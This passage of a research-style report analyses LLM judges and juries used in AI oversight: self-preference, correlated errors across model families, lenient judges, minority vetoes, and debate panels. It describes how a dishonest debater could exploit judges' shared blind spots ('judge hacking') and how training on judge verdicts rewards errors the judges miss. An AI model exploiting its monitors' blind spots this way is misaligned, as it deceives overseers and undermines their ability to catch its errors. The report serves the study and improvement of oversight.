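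This seems to conflict with the story-element experiment by Chae and colleagues. Without the labels described earlier, self-preference disappeared, and a small effect in the opposite direction remained after corrections for quality and severity. But unlike a list of story elements, a medical answer contains factual claims and prose that a model could recognise as its own. A model that identifies a certain drug as the right treatment will recommend it when writing an answer and approve of it when judging one.

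The medical study can't distinguish that kind of honest consistency from favouritism. The distinction matters less for oversight, because the judge is likely to miss its own mistakes either way. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research that links self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. It also cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, which would extend the problem beyond a single model or family.

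The danger grows when models from the same family write, criticise and grade the answers. Suppose a critic and a judge, each working alone, would miss 30% of the errors in an answer. If their mistakes are independent, 9% of the errors get past both, but if they miss exactly the same errors, 30% do, and the second check adds nothing. Training on the judge's verdicts then rewards the model that writes the answers for errors that the whole family misses.

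### What correlation does to a panel

A majority vote among several judges, though the obvious remedy, can magnify a bias they share. With eleven judges, as in the earlier example, a bias that lowers each judge's accuracy from 60% to 45% lowers the majority's accuracy from about 75% to 37%.

Overall accuracy can hide the fact that a panel does worse than a single judge on the questions where the bias operates. If the bias affects a third of the questions, for example, a single judge is right on 55% of all questions and the panel on about 62%.

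Independence is also rare. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures the shortfall with a formula from survey statistics:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. φ is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same items. n_eff is the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as the panel.

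The next table applies this to eleven judges. The last two columns assume that the share of judges who get an item right varies from item to item, following a beta distribution. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) used a model of this kind to predict the accuracy of real LLM juries to within 2 percentage points.

| Correlation between errors | Independent votes | Majority right if each judge is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each judge is right 45% of the time |
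|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 75% | 37% |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 68% | 41% |
| 0.39 | 2.2 | 62% | 44% |
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 45% |

Kohli measured the 0.39 for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct.

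The nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, while the predicted figure for independent judges with the same error patterns was about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Wrongly choosing "contradiction" accounted for 51% of these errors, although that label was correct for only 16.5% of the items overall. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

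Some of the items were ambiguous, so a judge who disagreed with most people may have interpreted the item reasonably. But the result was similar on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is clearly correct, where the panel was worth 2.0 votes.

Choosing models from different companies helped very little. In each of the three most similar pairs, the two judges came from different families. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.60. A panel with the best judge from each of the seven families was equivalent to only 1.9 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes either closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges or were too unstable to rely on.

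Other recent experiments had similar results. *SLMJury* (2026) tests how well small models judge whether answers are correct. Its best three-judge jury was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for its best single judge. When the judges debated each other, they were less accurate than the strongest judge among them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines 83 items on which a decision model called Jev was confidently wrong. The median verdict of three LLM judges was the same wrong answer on 82 of them. Some of the reference labels for these items may be mistaken, but if they are correct, consulting the LLMs would have caught almost none of these errors.

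These comparisons are a little unfair to panels, because a developer needs correct answers to find out which single judge is best. On Kohli's main task, the average judge was right about 67.5% of the time, so the panel did 4.5 points better than a judge chosen at random would on average. The panel protected against picking a poor judge, but it didn't correct errors that most of the judges shared.

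### Judges that approve almost everything

A majority vote works especially badly when every judge is too lenient. AICET's *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations* describes a 2025 study at the National University of Singapore. Fourteen LLMs wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and each model then judged whether each piece of feedback, including its own, was valid. The judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback (53.5%) but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback.

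The researchers wanted to estimate how often each model's feedback was valid. They measured each method by its largest error on any model:

| Method | Largest error |
|---|---|
| Individual judges | 17.6% |
| Majority vote | 14.8% |
| Minority veto: reject if at least 4 of 14 judges object | 2.8% |
| Regression using human labels | 1.2% |

The veto works because an objection from a lenient judge is evidence that the feedback is invalid. Suppose each of the fourteen judges rejects 25% of invalid feedback and 4% of valid feedback, and their errors are independent. A majority vote, which takes at least eight rejections, would then reject only about 1% of the invalid feedback. Requiring only four rejections would catch about 48% of it and reject only 0.2% of the valid feedback. The judges' errors are probably correlated in practice, so this example illustrates why the veto works but doesn't predict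 its actual rejection rates.

Even then, the veto would miss about half of the invalid feedback. A panel can accurately estimate a model's average quality without being able to identify which individual outputs are wrong, and training requires identifying them. The threshold of four also suits this panel because its judges are lenient. With harsh judges, a minority veto would reject a lot of good work.

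The regression uses human labels to estimate how often each judge accepts valid and invalid feedback. With the rates above, if a share v of a model's feedback is valid, the share a that a judge accepts is

a = 0.96v + 0.75(1 − v) = 0.75 + 0.21v

The judge accepts 93.9% of the feedback when 90% is valid, and still accepts 89.7% when only 70% is valid. The developer can recover the true valid share, v, from the share the judge accepts, a, using v = (a − 0.75)/0.21. But every percentage point of error in a becomes nearly 5 points of error in v, so the correction needs good human labels. AICET used labels for five models' feedback, which took about 200 hours of human work.

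### Voting and discussion after a debate

AISI's research agenda includes the questions of whether pooling raters' verdicts, weighting them by confidence, or letting raters talk before they judge improves oversight. The October 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues give early answers for people and LLMs judging debates.

The voting results come from grouping the answers of people who had already judged debates alone, so no new participants were involved. The analysis compared each group's verdict before and after the debate.

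| Human protocol | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion between one person and two LLMs | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Both voting gains were statistically significant. At almost 20 points, they were also larger than the 13-point gain for individuals in the same data, from 47.5% to 60.7%. But this difference mostly follows from the arithmetic of voting. The percentages are consistent with 72 groups of about three people. If three independent people are each right 47.5% of the time, their majority is right 46% of the time, and if each is right 60.7% of the time, their majority is right 66% of the time. Voting moves accuracy further from 50%, so it lowers the starting accuracy and raises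 the final accuracy.

The benefit of pooling is better measured after the debate, when the weighted vote was right 65.3% of the time and individuals were right 60.7% of the time. With 72 groups, that 4.6-point difference could easily be chance. Confidence still seems worth using, because people who gave a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 after the debate were right 74% of the time.

Discussion did not measurably add to what people had learned from the debate. Earlier research had found that discussion can greatly improve a group's accuracy, so the short sessions of 3 to 10 minutes may partly explain the lack of improvement.

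No panel protocol significantly improved the group accuracy of LLM judges, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. Most of these panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4 instructed to hold a true or a false belief about the topic. In half of the panels, the judges with the false belief outnumbered the others by one.

This design made improvement difficult. The debates tended to strengthen each judge's initial belief, so the vote usually preserved the majority the researchers had created. The results show that voting doesn't remove an error most of the panel shares, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary LLM panels, whose judges have no assigned beliefs.

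The copies showed conformity when they discussed their answers. In panels of three, 25% of the judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion, compared with 8% of those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, 54% of minority judges and 5% of majority judges changed their answer, and accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Accuracy fell from 93% to 82% even in panels whose majority began with the true belief, so requiring consensus sometimes led a correct majority to abandon its answer.

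| Panel | Correct minority judges who gave up their answer | Wrong minority judges who adopted the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three varied judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven varied judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the uniform panels, correct minorities gave way more often than wrong ones did. In the varied panels, wrong minorities gave way more often, though only the result for seven judges is statistically reliable. The seven varied judges were 61.3% accurate before the debate and 58.3% accurate after it. Discussion then raised their accuracy to 64.3%, so about half of that gain only made up for the earlier drop. The varied panels used five different models and gave each judge a different demographic profile, and the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered. Carro and colleagues did not test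 voting in varied panels.

### Juries against a debater that looks for weaknesses

Another reason to use several judges, besides average accuracy, is to make manipulation harder. Voudouris, Witte and Akata argued in 2026 that a dishonest debater could win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors, which they call judge hacking. According to Carro and colleagues, the three argue on theoretical grounds that a diverse jury could reduce this risk, but warn that judges with the same biases would not.

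Suppose a judge has a blind spot that covers 10% of the claims a debater might make. Against one judge, or three with the same blind spot, the debater can win with any of those claims. If three judges have independent blind spots of that size, a claim has to fall into at least two of them to win a majority, and only 2.8% of claims do.

The jury made successful false claims rarer but didn't eliminate them. A debater in training may try thousands of arguments and need only one type that works. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments measure average performance, because the debaters argued assigned statements and could not search for claims that the judges would get wrong.

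*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* approaches the same problem by changing the debate instead of the judge. It assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, tries to establish a claim, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. The paper's protocol lets Bob tamper with some of the judge's answers. To win, Alice would then presumably need a case that holds up even when a few answers are wrong, so she couldn't rely on a single error by the judge. A jury would help if it made ε smaller, but the protocol would still depend on errors being rare, and a widely shared bias could make them common.

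### Putting people and models on one panel

People seem to share fewer errors with one another than LLMs do. Kohli estimates that ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, while nine LLMs were worth 2.2 to 2.5 on the same tasks. But the comparison favours people because the most common human label defined the correct answer. If most people made the same mistake, it would count as correct, and the LLMs that avoided it would be marked wrong.

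The fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much one person's errors overlap with an AI's. On the 280 sentences where the AI had low confidence, unassisted people were wrong on 38.5% of those the AI got wrong and 28.7% of those it got right, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.10 between their errors. By Kohli's formula, a person and an AI would together count as about 1.8 independent votes, compared with 1.4 for two typical LLMs from Kohli's panel.

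The two correlations come from different tasks, so they aren't strictly comparable. Individual people also make many careless mistakes, which lower the correlation without making their judgement more useful. The AI was unsure about those sentences, but when it is confidently wrong, perhaps because a falsehood is widespread online, people may be wrong for the same reason.

The two votes are also not independent if the person sees the AI's answer first, as the annotators who saw GPT-4's labels did. The mixed discussions by Carro and colleagues did not test independent votes either, because the researchers had assigned the two LLMs opposite sides to argue. To find out whether a mixed panel is worthwhile, a developer can have people and models separately judge the same sample of outputs, check their verdicts against reliable answers, and calculate how often both make the same mistakes.
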